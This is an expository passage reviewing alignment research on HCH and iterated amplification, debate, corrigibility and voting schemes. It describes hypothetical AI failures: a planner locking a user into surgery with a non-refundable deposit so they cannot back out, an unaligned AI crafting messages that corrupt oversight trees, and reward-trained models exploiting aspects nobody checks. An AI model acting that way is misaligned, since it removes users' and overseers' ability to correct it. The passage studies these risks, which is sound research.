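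Christiano also tried to work out when a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Imagine a random process that produces questions, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces Q. The complexity of Q is then −log µ(Q), so common questions count as simple. Half the time, the process picks a random question and then one of that question's N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ can therefore come up through any question that leads to it:

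µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Here Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that have Q′ as a subquestion. Q′ is therefore simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, or less than 1/32 with 16 subquestions. For example, "When did this happen?" might be a subquestion of questions about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu and many other things.

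Christiano doubts that this is the right definition of complexity, but the calculation shows that the protection and the loss have the same source. A subquestion becomes simpler by revealing less about the question it came from, and a participant who can't guess what a subquestion is for also can't tell whether the answer will help the asker.

### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight

Saunders named the two arrangements in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). In low-bandwidth oversight, participants see only questions and replies from a limited set, though they can pass on longer material without looking at it. In high-bandwidth oversight, they read whatever they can in the time they have.

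| | Low-bandwidth oversight | High-bandwidth oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each participant sees | Perhaps ten words | As much as they can read in fifteen minutes to a day |
| Keeps | The chance to test inputs for manipulation in advance | Common sense, tact and other skills that people can't explain |
| Loses | Any skill that needs the whole case | Security, since one corrupted participant can corrupt others |
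| Developers must first work out | How to split tasks safely, and exactly what corrigibility is | Much less, because participants can use their own judgement |

The eye surgery tree is high-bandwidth, since A1 reads ten whole posts. Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, but Saunders warned that people often judge the method by high-bandwidth examples like this one, find it plausible, and then feel reassured that Christiano expects it to work. Saunders said that in the low-bandwidth version, humans work out explicitly how to reason and the AI learns from that, so it no longer really learns to reason from humans. He became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood this.

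Christiano had some evidence that small steps can replace a skill that seems indivisible. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the ears are pointy because two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which is all the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of small questions could recognise the cat by following the same steps in reverse.

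Three rounds are not many, and the debaters had seen the whole picture before splitting it into parts. Anyone can also settle a disagreement about a picture by checking its pixels, but no similar check settles whether the swimmer wants permission to say no.

High-bandwidth oversight avoids this problem, and Saunders noted that Christiano thought other techniques might make it secure. Saunders saw high-bandwidth oversight as a possible fallback for limited tasks over a limited time. It is also a sensible place to begin experiments, since people who can't split a task with fifteen minutes and plenty of context won't be able to split it with only ten words of context.

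### A bad split

In a low-bandwidth tree, splitting a question carelessly can do harm even when every answer is good. For example, Christiano warned against splitting "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?"

Suppose that, according to V, the swimmer wants to see well in the pool, dislikes paying for new glasses and is somewhat afraid of operations. Surgery may then score highest. The swimmer might back out at the last minute, which would lower the score, so the best plan by V might include a non-refundable deposit. The participant who proposes this bears the swimmer no ill will, but had to do well by V. V doesn't change when the swimmer says no, so turning the swimmer's wishes into a fixed standard took away their right to correct the system.

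In Christiano's rewording, V is only a best guess, so the swimmer's refusal is evidence that the guess was wrong, and there is a reason to ask before acting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that surgery is worth 10 to the swimmer if V is right and −200 if V is wrong, that glasses are worth 0, and that asking first lowers the value of either outcome by 1. Someone who takes V as given compares 10 for going ahead with 9 for asking, and goes ahead. Someone who thinks V has a 10% chance of being wrong gets −11 for going ahead (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200) and 8 for asking (0.9 × 10 − 1), so they ask.

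Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the swimmer's values would include this uncertainty. Saunders had misread the example too, and Dai guessed that it would have confused more than 80% of readers. But the uncertainty no longer protects the swimmer if the chance of error falls to one in a thousand, because going ahead is then worth about 9.8 and asking about 9, so the participant stops asking.

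This is why participants also need Christiano's other rule, which is to reject any plan that stops the user from intervening. Saunders asked whether the original split would be acceptable if the first participant understood the user very well, or if the second didn't push V too hard. Christiano said no. He thought "What behavior is best?" was a bad question to ask when deciding what to do, though a reasonable one for predicting which action the user would rate highest.

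He expected that a tree with no bad splits would have to be larger to perform as well. Someone also has to recognise the bad splits. The person who writes both subquestions has a good chance of noticing one, but the person who receives the second subquestion sees only a reasonable question and a description of some values.

### Disloyal or just incompetent?

Christiano's main reply to Dai was that most of the failures Dai predicted would be due to incompetence. He had said the same about the system that hacks a bank without knowing that its user would object. Saunders distinguished *intent corrigibility*, which means never trying to bring about something bad for the user, from *consequence corrigibility*, which means acting so that the user stays in control. If you approve of a bank robbery as long as you don't go to jail, and you are jailed because your system underestimated the police,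 the system has intent corrigibility but not consequence corrigibility.

On this view, the tree only has to guarantee good intent. Saunders thought that participants who see very little could be loyal but not competent enough to keep anyone in control, and that showing them a lot could make them competent but might also make them disloyal. He didn't know whether any amount of information in between would make them both loyal and competent enough.

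Christiano had three aims: to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, to find out whether corrigible systems tend to improve, and to make them competent enough for that improvement to begin. He thought Dai's concerns applied to the first aim but probably mattered most for the third. He considered the bank hack an easy mistake to avoid, and not nearly bad enough to stop a system from improving.

Dai answered that an AI that can't understand users as well as a typical person must either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Another commenter, zhukeepa, compared this to helping a very awkward friend who went on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and read from them when he was stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong with it in a way that keeps him from making similar mistakes.

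Christiano didn't think a safe AI needed this sort of understanding. Judging whether a permanent agreement is good takes great sophistication, but an AI needs very little to notice that signing it is a big decision and ask first. Similarly, a participant who has no idea what the swimmer really wants can still see that surgery is hard to undo.

That is a good reply for dramatic, irreversible actions. It helps less with a system that gives slightly tactless or literal advice to millions of people, because no single answer looks important enough to check. "It meant well" can also describe a wide range of systems. Dai asked how badly a system could misunderstand someone's values before we should stop saying that it was trying to do what they wanted, and Christiano had no precise answer.

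### What does "corrigible" mean?

Part of the disagreement was over the word "corrigibility". In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano listed what he wanted from an AI, including help with making better decisions, clarifying his preferences and staying in effective control of his resources. Dai reasonably took this to require at least a near-human understanding of the user. Christiano explained that he meant helping with these things as well as the system could, however limited its abilities. He added, "Even that's not exactly right, and I don't have a simple definition." Dai put a note at the top of his post saying that they used the word differently.

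Christiano called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. He agreed that a small set of simple questions would not reliably detect ambiguity. He hoped for a starting point that does no harmful optimization and gets better at understanding people as it is amplified.

The same 2017 post explains why he thought the starting point could be crude. Even with a rough picture of someone's preferences, you can predict that they would object to a robot that lied to them or ignored its off switch. A system that gets this much right should be open to correction on the rest. This answers part of Dai's argument, because a system can apply preferences this simple even when it sees only a small piece of a question. But deception that uses only true statements is harder to recognise from one piece.

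*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* questions whether correction would go far enough. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will fix the leaks they see, but the ship has to survive ocean storms after ten years of wear, which requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Similarly, users can correct the misunderstandings they notice, but the improvement stops when the remaining ones don't show up in testing.

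In 2017 Christiano gave "maybe 50–50" odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and use to analyse AI systems. Whether such a concept exists matters more for a low-bandwidth tree than for a single assistant, because if participants can't rely on their own feel for what is helpful, someone has to give them a definition.

### "Human transistors"

Saunders suggested that developers could make up for the small inputs by training participants thoroughly in advance, for instance with a written manual. Dai replied that people who see only fragments can't use their natural ability to understand others, so they would be "human transistors", like the tiny switches in a computer chip. Trainers can teach a reliable procedure for detecting when someone has misunderstood a request only if they know one, and in that case they could program a computer to follow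 it.

This resembles Yudkowsky's Chinese Room, in which well-meaning people carry out a program they don't understand. Yudkowsky feared the program might be harmful. Dai argues that even a good program needs an author, so how the system treats people depends on whether the author got the program right, and hardly at all on the participants' kindness.

Apart from speeding up slow algorithms, the one advantage Christiano saw in using people was that, even with very small inputs, they can express much more than anything a programmer writes by hand. Saunders gave the example of asking participants what a word could mean in a sentence, which would be far easier than writing a dictionary if none existed. Dai objected that dictionaries already exist.

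The comparison with transistors is slightly overstated. Someone who reads "May I book an operation for a person without asking them?" can answer no without any training, and that answer comes from their own values. But the question only helps if someone higher in the tree thinks to ask it, and Dai expects the tree to lose the skill of noticing when to ask.

Christiano partly agreed with Dai about how amplification might succeed. He thought that if it worked, there was about a 50% chance it would rely on an explicit method of reasoning that researchers understand, and about a 50% chance it would rely on a messier one learned from people. Dai pointed out that in the first case the overseer needn't be human. The system might still be good, but its goodness wouldn't have come from the participants.

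### Later views

Dai hasn't changed his mind. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he has tried to get others to see, with separate entries for corrigibility and iterated amplification. When a reader asked whether anyone had made progress on the problems, Dai replied in the comments that Christiano had acknowledged some of those with iterated amplification and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

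Christiano later said, as quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction*, that it is usually better to work instead on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows. He thought honest reporting got at the core of corrigibility and made it much clearer what people want from a system.

Potham (2025) keeps the idea of corrigibility without splitting questions into a tree, and proposes models whose only goal is to empower a particular person to guide and correct them. This puts that person's right to object first. But the model still has to judge what would empower them, and by Dai's argument it would probably need to see the whole case to do that.

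Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, rejects iterated amplification because he doesn't expect it to produce powerful enough systems. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to rescue Christiano's idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of. He compares this AI to someone who is proud of being honest and admires a person who values honesty. They wouldn't trick their hero into thinking them honest, because as soon as they think of the trick, they imagine the hero disapproving of it. The imagined hero judges the whole plan, so this approach avoids the loss that comes from splitting a judgement into pieces. But that judgement is only as good as the agent's picture of the real person, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe AI.

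## Harmful questions and answers that spread through the tree

Splitting a judgement can make a tree's answers tactless even when everyone in it still wants to help. Two other failures come from what the participants read. A subquestion might persuade its reader to stop helping, or an answer might be so compelling that one participant after another passes it up the tree, whether or not it is true.

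### Questions that change the reader's mind

David Udell, the philosophy graduate student who argued that a tree would share the goals of a carefully chosen person, made an exception for "adversarial questions". Such a question changes a participant's mind about their goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. They may then choose their answers to steer the people above them.

The term comes from machine learning. Suppose a model learns to spot bone tumours in X-rays from one hospital, where all the images have the same tint. It may rely on the tint and then fail on another hospital's X-rays. Anyone who knows this can adjust the colours to get the diagnosis they want. Udell thinks people may have similar weaknesses. Human judgement works reasonably well on the questions people have had time to think of, but a huge tree would generate many more.

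Some of these questions might contain an ideological argument. Political manifestos have persuaded people to give up their old goals and fight for new ones. Udell doesn't consider this a serious danger if the participant is a level-headed researcher who expects such arguments, especially if messages are limited to 280 characters. But a commenter pointed out that the first message only has to get the reader to ask another question, and the answers can continue the persuasion.

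Udell worries more about threats. A participant might use a theorem-proving program to check a theory for unpleasant consequences and get back a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of the participant and torture them forever unless the participant does a certain thing. A careful person would look for a mistake in the proof, but might obey if they found none. Nobody has come across a convincing argument of this kind, so such arguments must be rare among the ideas people have already explored, but they could still be common among ideas people haven't explored.

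The most general danger is text that changes people for no reason we would recognise. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill 280 characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Udell finds it plausible that a few would change a reader's goals, because the human brain did not evolve to be secure. Nobody would find one by accident, but a participant might start a powerful computer search that finds one. Udell compares this to the difference between picking library books at random and reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you.

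### Safeguards and what they cost

Udell's main safeguard is a rulebook for the participants. It would forbid open-ended searches through possible computer programs. It might also instruct participants to reply that they cannot safely answer questions about politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice, including how to respond to threats). The rules can put whole subjects off limits, so they don't need to list every dangerous question. Udell would also tightly limit the length of messages.

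Udell also suggests having extra participants read everyone's work and cut off any branch that seems to have turned against the asker. This would roughly double the work of running the tree. William Saunders proposed checking questions before participants see them, by having two AI debaters argue about whether a question is too manipulative to show. The commenter objected that a debater wins by convincing the judge by any means, including manipulation, so the judge now faces the same risk as the participant.

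Reviewers are much better at catching random failures than failures caused by a persuasive argument. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him vote on every decision and their bad days are independent, two of them will have a bad day together on about three days in a trillion. Extra copies don't help against a persuasive argument, though, because a reviewer who reads the whole transcript is exposed to the argument too. So reviewers need some advantage over the person they are reviewing, such as a warning or a summary that leaves out the argument.

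Even so, Udell concluded that the problem is tractable, partly because of an intuition Udell attributes to Christiano. People design safeguards deliberately, while dangerous questions mostly arise by chance, so safeguards should make better use of extra computing power and stay ahead of those questions as the tree grows.

Wei Dai thought Udell was overselling these solutions. The argument about chance fails if someone outside the tree is trying to attack it. An unaligned AI could search for a message that looks innocent but causes some participant, several levels down, to write an adversarial question. The tree could then receive the result of a dangerous search even if it never ran one itself. Udell replied that the essay assumed no AI-assisted adversary had access to the tree yet.

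That is a strong assumption for a system that looks things up. In the eye surgery tree, for example, A1 reads ten Reddit posts, which anyone could have written.

Dai also pointed out that a tree that refuses political questions can't help people make moral and social progress, which may need to keep pace with technology. Udell accepted this limitation, saying that people reason hopelessly badly about politics and that a later, more powerful aligned system could help with it. Udell was more worried about refusing questions on decision theory, because researchers might need it to finish solving alignment and an adversary might make a real threat that somebody has to answer. Udell called this part of the reply inadequate.

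The refusals also conflict with the most ambitious meaning of inheriting someone's values, which is to give the answer they would reach after very long thought. Someone who thought for a thousand years would surely change some of their values, sometimes for good reasons. It is hard to write rules that separate good arguments about values from manipulative ones, so the rules forbid both. They may therefore keep the tree's answers consistent only with the values people had when they wrote the rules.

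### Answers that people feel they must pass on

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and harsh critic of HCH, describes how it could fail without anyone's goals changing. Someone far down the tree ignores their question and replies, "the top-level question asker urgently needs to know X!", followed by an argument. If people who read such arguments tend to pass them on, this one may reach the top. In a very large tree, many participants will send similar messages. People who receive several but have room to pass on only one will choose the one that seems most important. The message that reaches the top has therefore been selected repeatedly for persuasiveness, perhaps without ever having to be true.

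Suppose A1 reads a Reddit post claiming that eye clinics hide cases of blindness. Instead of listing factors, A1 writes back that whoever asked the original question must be told immediately. A can't check the claim, but passing it on takes one sentence, and somebody might lose their sight if A leaves it out, so A passes it on out of kindness. The top participant does the same for the same reason, and the swimmer hears about a scandal that nobody has investigated.

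*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of a discussion in which several people raised this worry. Donald Hobson expected a small, perfect HCH to roughly preserve human values, but thought a big one would probably produce "ultra-viral memes that aren't really what you wanted". Charlie Steiner was more pessimistic, and suggested that applying the same process at level after level produces whatever output most reliably leads to itself.

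Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he had hope only for a version in which participants follow strict procedures. He said that a participant given a small chemistry problem should solve it, because doing anything else adds noise to the whole system. Hobson added that other branches would already be working on the bigger problems. Joe Collman, who took part in the same discussion, said that he would still ignore the question if he had something more useful to report. Garrabrant answered that, in that case, he wouldn't build an HCH out of Collman.

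Strict procedures would probably stop many of these messages. But Garrabrant also thought that his version should work about as well on physics problems if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans. The participants would then contribute good faith and a method, and whoever was using the tree would have to supply most of the human values.

### A small calculation

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose everyone in the tree asks b subquestions. Then there are bᵈ participants at depth d, meaning d levels below the top. Each of them starts an urgent message with probability q, which gives qbᵈ messages on average. To get into the final answer, a message has to get past the d people above its sender, including the top participant. If each of them passes it on with probability s, the expected number that get through is

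qbᵈ × sᵈ = q(bs)ᵈ.

If each participant asks three subquestions, there are about 3.5 billion participants at depth 20. If one in a thousand of them starts a message (q = 0.001), there are about 3.5 million messages. The table shows how many get through from three depths.

| Chance that each person passes a message on | From depth 10 | From depth 20 | From depth 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
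| s = 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 11,000 |

The number of messages that reach the top of the tree depends heavily on whether bs is greater than 1. If each person asks three subquestions, the threshold is s = 1/3. Above it, each extra level adds senders faster than the people in between can filter out their messages. Below it, even an infinitely deep tree delivers a total of only q/(1 − bs) messages, which is 0.01 when s = 0.3. Making people modestly more sceptical could therefore greatly reduce the number of messages that get through.

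The model leaves out the selection that worried Wentworth, because it makes every message equally persuasive. Suppose instead that people pass on most messages with probability 0.3, but one message in a thousand is so gripping that they pass it on with probability 0.9. This barely changes the average probability, but the expected number of gripping messages from depth 20 becomes 0.001 × 0.001 × 2.7²⁰, or about 420. A test of how participants respond to typical messages would miss these almost completely.

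The model also treats people's decisions as independent, though copies of one person will tend to be fooled by the same messages. If each participant passes on either everything or nothing, then at s = 0.5 the top participant blocks every message half the time, and the average of 3.3 comes entirely from the other half. The model also doesn't limit how many messages fit into one answer, let people rewrite a message, or include reviewers. Making everyone discard surprising news isn't a solution, because some urgent messages are true. If the clinics were hiding cases of blindness, the swimmer would want to know.

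### What a lasting message would look like

One commenter on Udell's essay expected the harmful messages that last to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11", rather than a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes whoever sees it. The commenter argued that such a pattern would have to be exactly right, so the first person who copied it slightly wrong would break it. A message can last only if people who receive a damaged version tend to restore it.

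Very sad writing, for example, might make its readers write sadly too. A way of framing a problem could persist similarly, because people usually answer a question in the terms in which it was asked. Other candidates were a joke too funny not to share, a seductive conspiracy theory, and a good argument that everyone should be working on something else. The commenter called these attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to return to after a small disturbance. They aren't all harmful, but they persist because of how human psychology works, not necessarily because the reasoning is good.

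Udell, who had been thinking mostly of the flashing lights, was persuaded. This makes the problem less dramatic but harder to avoid, because people invent conspiracy theories even if strange computer searches are banned. However, the commenter thought attractors are easier to get rid of than engineered inputs, since changing how the tree works might remove them.

Attractors are a particular problem for someone who wants to change their mind. A participant at the top who knows they may be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking might ask their copies to find anything that could transform their outlook. The commenter expected the copies to return attractors instead of the truth, because the question asks for messages that strongly affect the reader.

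Another reader objected that if a good enough imitation of us ends up somewhere strange, our own research would have ended up there too. The commenter agreed that ordinary human thought probably has attractors, but gave two reasons to expect worse ones in HCH. Everyone in it has the same psychology, and a message between them conveys far less than a person can remember from their own earlier thinking. The first reason would not apply to a tree of varied people, and the second would be weaker if participants could hold long conversations.

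### Do shared aims solve the problem?

Wentworth based much of his pessimism on how real organisations behave. Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought this inference was hasty. In economic theories of why firms exist and why markets waste resources, the participants always want different things. If they all wanted the same thing, the theories would no longer predict most of that waste. Copies of one person have no reason to claim credit for each other's work. They also cost very little compared with real employees, so a tree can use as many coordinators as it needs.

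Wentworth had also studied these theories, but he thought instead that the hard part is finding out who contributed what, even when nobody lies about it. Most of the start-ups he had worked for had about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They avoided much of this negotiation by agreeing that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Even though they were honest with each other, they had needed a price to communicate how much a risk mattered. Dai accepted the example but pointed out that people with different aims also distort prices. He still wanted to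 know why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more hopeful than Wentworth, because identical copies should have less office politics and developers can work out one careful procedure that every copy will follow, whereas a company has to train each employee. He thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, provided they had time to get used to the procedure. He agreed that selection among messages could be a major problem, but saw little real-world evidence that it would be enough by itself to make teams useless.

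Wentworth imagined a tree made up of copies of himself and expected them to refuse to take part. He thought that in a freer arrangement, with small teams and open forums, they would watch for persuasive nonsense and would probably cope. He distrusted this conclusion because most people probably believe that an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual problems, and most of them are probably wrong. He would be much more optimistic if the participants could run experiments. A message would then sometimes have to pass an experimental test as well as convince a series of readers.

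Dai's argument answers many complaints about bureaucracy well, but it doesn't address how messages are selected. People who share every aim can still all find the same false claim alarming. Wentworth added that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without any selfish plan, and that an answer spreads further without its counterevidence. Shah's point about procedures is more useful here. In the calculation above, a rule that lowered s from 0.5 to 0.3 in every copy at once would move the tree across the dividing line. No company could change all its employees so evenly, but any gap in the rule would also be repeated in every copy.

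### From a bad message to a harmful goal

A false scare about eye clinics makes the tree's answers wrong, but it doesn't make the tree pursue goals that people don't share. Christiano thinks most errors a participant might make would not contribute to anything in the tree that pursues a goal on a large scale. A participant who gets bored or misreads a question makes the answer worse, but doesn't push the whole tree toward any particular goal.

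He also reminds critics that the participants would be real people doing a job, with colleagues to talk to and supervisors to discuss difficult cases with. If a model started to bribe or threaten them through its answers, the developers would notice and should stop rewarding it. He worries more that a model trained hard enough might produce text that leads the people reading it to behave badly, and he thinks the participants' own motives are a small part of the problem.

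This is convincing for boredom and misreading, which cause errors with no common direction, but selection can push errors in one direction. Suppose two versions of the clinic story are circulating, and one adds that anybody who doubts it has been fooled by the clinics. Readers will drop that version less often, so it will gradually replace the other. The tree will then contain a story that resists correction, even though nobody intended this.

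Christiano doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He counts selection among the patterns that spread through a group as one of the harmful pressures he hopes to remove. He said he was still struggling with these problems but believed there were plausible ways to deal with them. One critic objected that any solution has to work even when someone is actively trying to break it.

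## How small errors add up in a question tree

Ordinary mistakes can also lead a tree to bad answers, even when nobody attacks it and no alarming message spreads through it. A big tree gives people many chances to make such mistakes.

Suppose every participant asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 participants. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody makes one is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%.

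The obvious remedy is to give each question to three copies and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, at least two of them are wrong about three times in 10,000. The chance that all 121 majority answers are right is then about 96%, but the work triples. If the copies all fail on the same 1% of questions, every vote is unanimous and the chance stays at 30%.

The table shows the chance of getting through a whole tree without a mistake. It adds a larger tree, with ten levels below the top, and an intermediate case in which copies share one mistake in ten.

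| Copies per question | 121 questions, independent mistakes | 121 questions, one mistake in ten shared | 88,573 questions, independent mistakes | 88,573 questions, one mistake in ten shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 96% | 86% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 89% | 42% | Almost 0 |
| 7 | Almost 100% | 89% | 97% | Almost 0 |

If the copies make mistakes independently, having a few extra copies vote is enough to make even the large tree reliable. But if they share one in ten of their mistakes, adding more voters can't raise the small tree's accuracy above 89%, and the large tree has almost no chance of being right.

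These figures are pessimistic because they treat every mistake as fatal, while people notice some of the bad replies they receive. If each person asks three subquestions and catches more than two-thirds of the mistakes in the replies, the average number of mistakes that reach the top stays limited however deep the tree is, as with the urgent messages. But people are bad at catching mistakes they would have made themselves.

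### Why mistakes about values tend to be shared

Voting can still work when voters share influences, and *Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem about when it fails. Let S be whatever the voters have in common on a given occasion, such as their training, and let p(S) be the chance that each of them is right given S. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below ½. More votes can make up for a shared influence that makes everyone slightly less accurate, but if the influence makes each voter wrong more often than right, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, if each copy has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is 65% with three copies and about 98% with 99.

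Hugh drops a digit in a sum when his attention lapses, and another copy's attention will probably lapse somewhere else. Anyone who doubts the result can also do the sum another way. But if Hugh thinks it is silly to be afraid of operations, every copy of C will give the swimmer's fear too little weight, and the top participant may take their agreement as confirmation.

Voting doesn't always fix arithmetic mistakes, because copies who all learned the wrong formula will make the same one. It does help with judgements that depend on someone's mood, since those vary from copy to copy. A tree of different people would also remove Hugh's personal quirks, but not biases that most people have.

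Different AI models also share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting a better one could explain part of that gap, so the 87% figure is clearer evidence of shared mistakes. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models come from the same developer, share an architecture, or are more accurate. Iterated amplification uses copies of a single model, which is close to the worst case for shared mistakes.

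### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a more careful kind of vote. He was mainly concerned about participants who, with some small probability ε, stop trying to help, and less about slips. If someone consults ten such participants and any one of them can ruin the answer, the risk is about 10ε. After a few rounds of amplification, failure could become almost certain.

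In Christiano's scheme, three copies, each with an independent chance ε of being bad, discuss the question and propose an answer each. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most votes. Two bad copies can outvote the good one, but the chance of getting two is only about 3ε². The chance of getting one is much higher, about 3ε. If the good copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the scheme picks the bad copy's proposal a third of the time, so the overall risk is still about ε, but it falls to about 3ε² if they always can.

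Even a perfect vote helps only if the participants are fairly reliable to begin with. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the risk by ten and a perfect vote follows. One round then turns a risk of ε into 3(10ε)², or 300ε². The risk shrinks with each round if it starts below about one in 300, and grows if it starts above that. For example, one round reduces a risk of one in a thousand to about 0.03%, but raises a risk of one in a hundred to about 3%.

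Engineers have long protected computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano gave several reasons why this is harder with people:

- A calculation has one right result, but a question about a user might have 99 good answers and one bad one. Copies who choose among them at random will rarely agree, and if they can't recognise the bad answer, the risk stays at 1%.
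- A bad participant who is much cleverer than the others could dominate the discussion.
- Participants who spend time judging each other's proposals have less time for the question itself.

One reader pointed out that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If most copies fail on some question, the scheme makes failure more likely. Christiano relies on low-bandwidth oversight to handle such questions, and it might catch a manipulative one. But "How much should a fear of operations count?" is not manipulative, and developers who share Hugh's view of fear won't see anything wrong with his answer.

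### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most impressive demonstration of splitting and voting. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

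Each call gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from faulty reasoning. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

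If each answer is right with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes, and there are s steps, then the chance of getting every step right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ,

assuming that mistakes are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer. With one mistake per thousand answers, the chance of a perfect run without voting is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The lead that you need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in principle the method can go far beyond a million.

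The researchers' ability to check every step matters a great deal. Because they supplied the strategy, each position had exactly one right move, which they knew. They could measure the error rate on a sample, then choose the model and the vote lead to match. They could also test whether mistakes were independent, and found that two runs on the same 10,000 steps had no mistakes in common. Right answers were identical, so votes were easy to count.

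None of this works for C's question about the frequent swimmer. There is no answer key from which to measure p, two good replies may look quite different, and copies that all agree may share a blind spot. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, carrying out a plan, from *insight*, coming up with one, and their experiment tests only execution. They also suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, because agents that each see so little are easy to audit and can't easily conspire. That seems right for moving discs, but each step taken by the planner that booked 15 restaurants also looked fine on its own.

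The method can fail even when every step has a known answer. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. Most steps were easy, but a few were so hard that the model usually got them wrong. With 16 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle 96% of the time. It never solved the slightly shorter puzzle with 15 a side, because the vote kept selecting the same wrong move.

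They fixed this by giving the model more context when its copies' votes on a move disagreed. The model then worked out eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, so it could detect that a bad move led to trouble. The success rate with 15 pieces rose to 100%. This supports Dai's complaint that dividing work into very small parts deprives people of context they need. But the fix applies only when the copies disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make.

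### Considerations that nobody asks about

Voting also can't correct for the wrong set of questions, even if every participant answers correctly. If neither the ten Reddit posts nor the clinical trial mentions how long patients must stay out of the pool after eye surgery, three copies each of A1 and A2 will still return lists that omit it, and B and C will work from those lists.

*Recursive reward modelling*, a 2018 method related to iterated amplification, shows why such a gap can be worse than mere neglect. AI assistants help a person judge the work of a more capable model. For example, someone training a model to write fantasy novels might have one assistant summarise the plot, another check the grammar and a third assess the prose. Training then pushes the model to do well on those points. The split has to cover every aspect of the book, because the model may handle an unchecked aspect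 in any way at all, including ways the person would hate.

This danger comes mostly from training by reward. A model trained to get high ratings has an incentive to sacrifice anything that nobody rates if doing so improves its ratings on the rest. A model trained to imitate Hugh's answers will leave out what he forgets, but it has no incentive to exploit those omissions.

The 2018 proposal suggests having one agent split the evaluation and another look for what is missing, or judging splits by their real-world results. The second agent would help with simple forgetfulness, but if it is another copy of Hugh, it will probably miss whatever Hugh doesn't think is important. Real-world results don't have this problem, but iterated amplification is meant for decisions where waiting for results takes too long. The proposal also leaves open whether the mistakes of early assistants lead to larger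 ones later or whether training could be set up to dampen them.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Experiments on debate revealed the other failure that voting can't fix. In debate, two AI models play the game that Christiano tried with the picture of a cat, narrowing their disagreement until a person can judge it. Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments, told AXRP that debate is another way to use the kind of tree in HCH. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other leads the judge down a single path to a flaw. If a capable opponent can't find one, the judge can trust the whole tree.

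This only works if the opponent knows where to look. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so it must contain a flaw, but neither knows where the flaw is.

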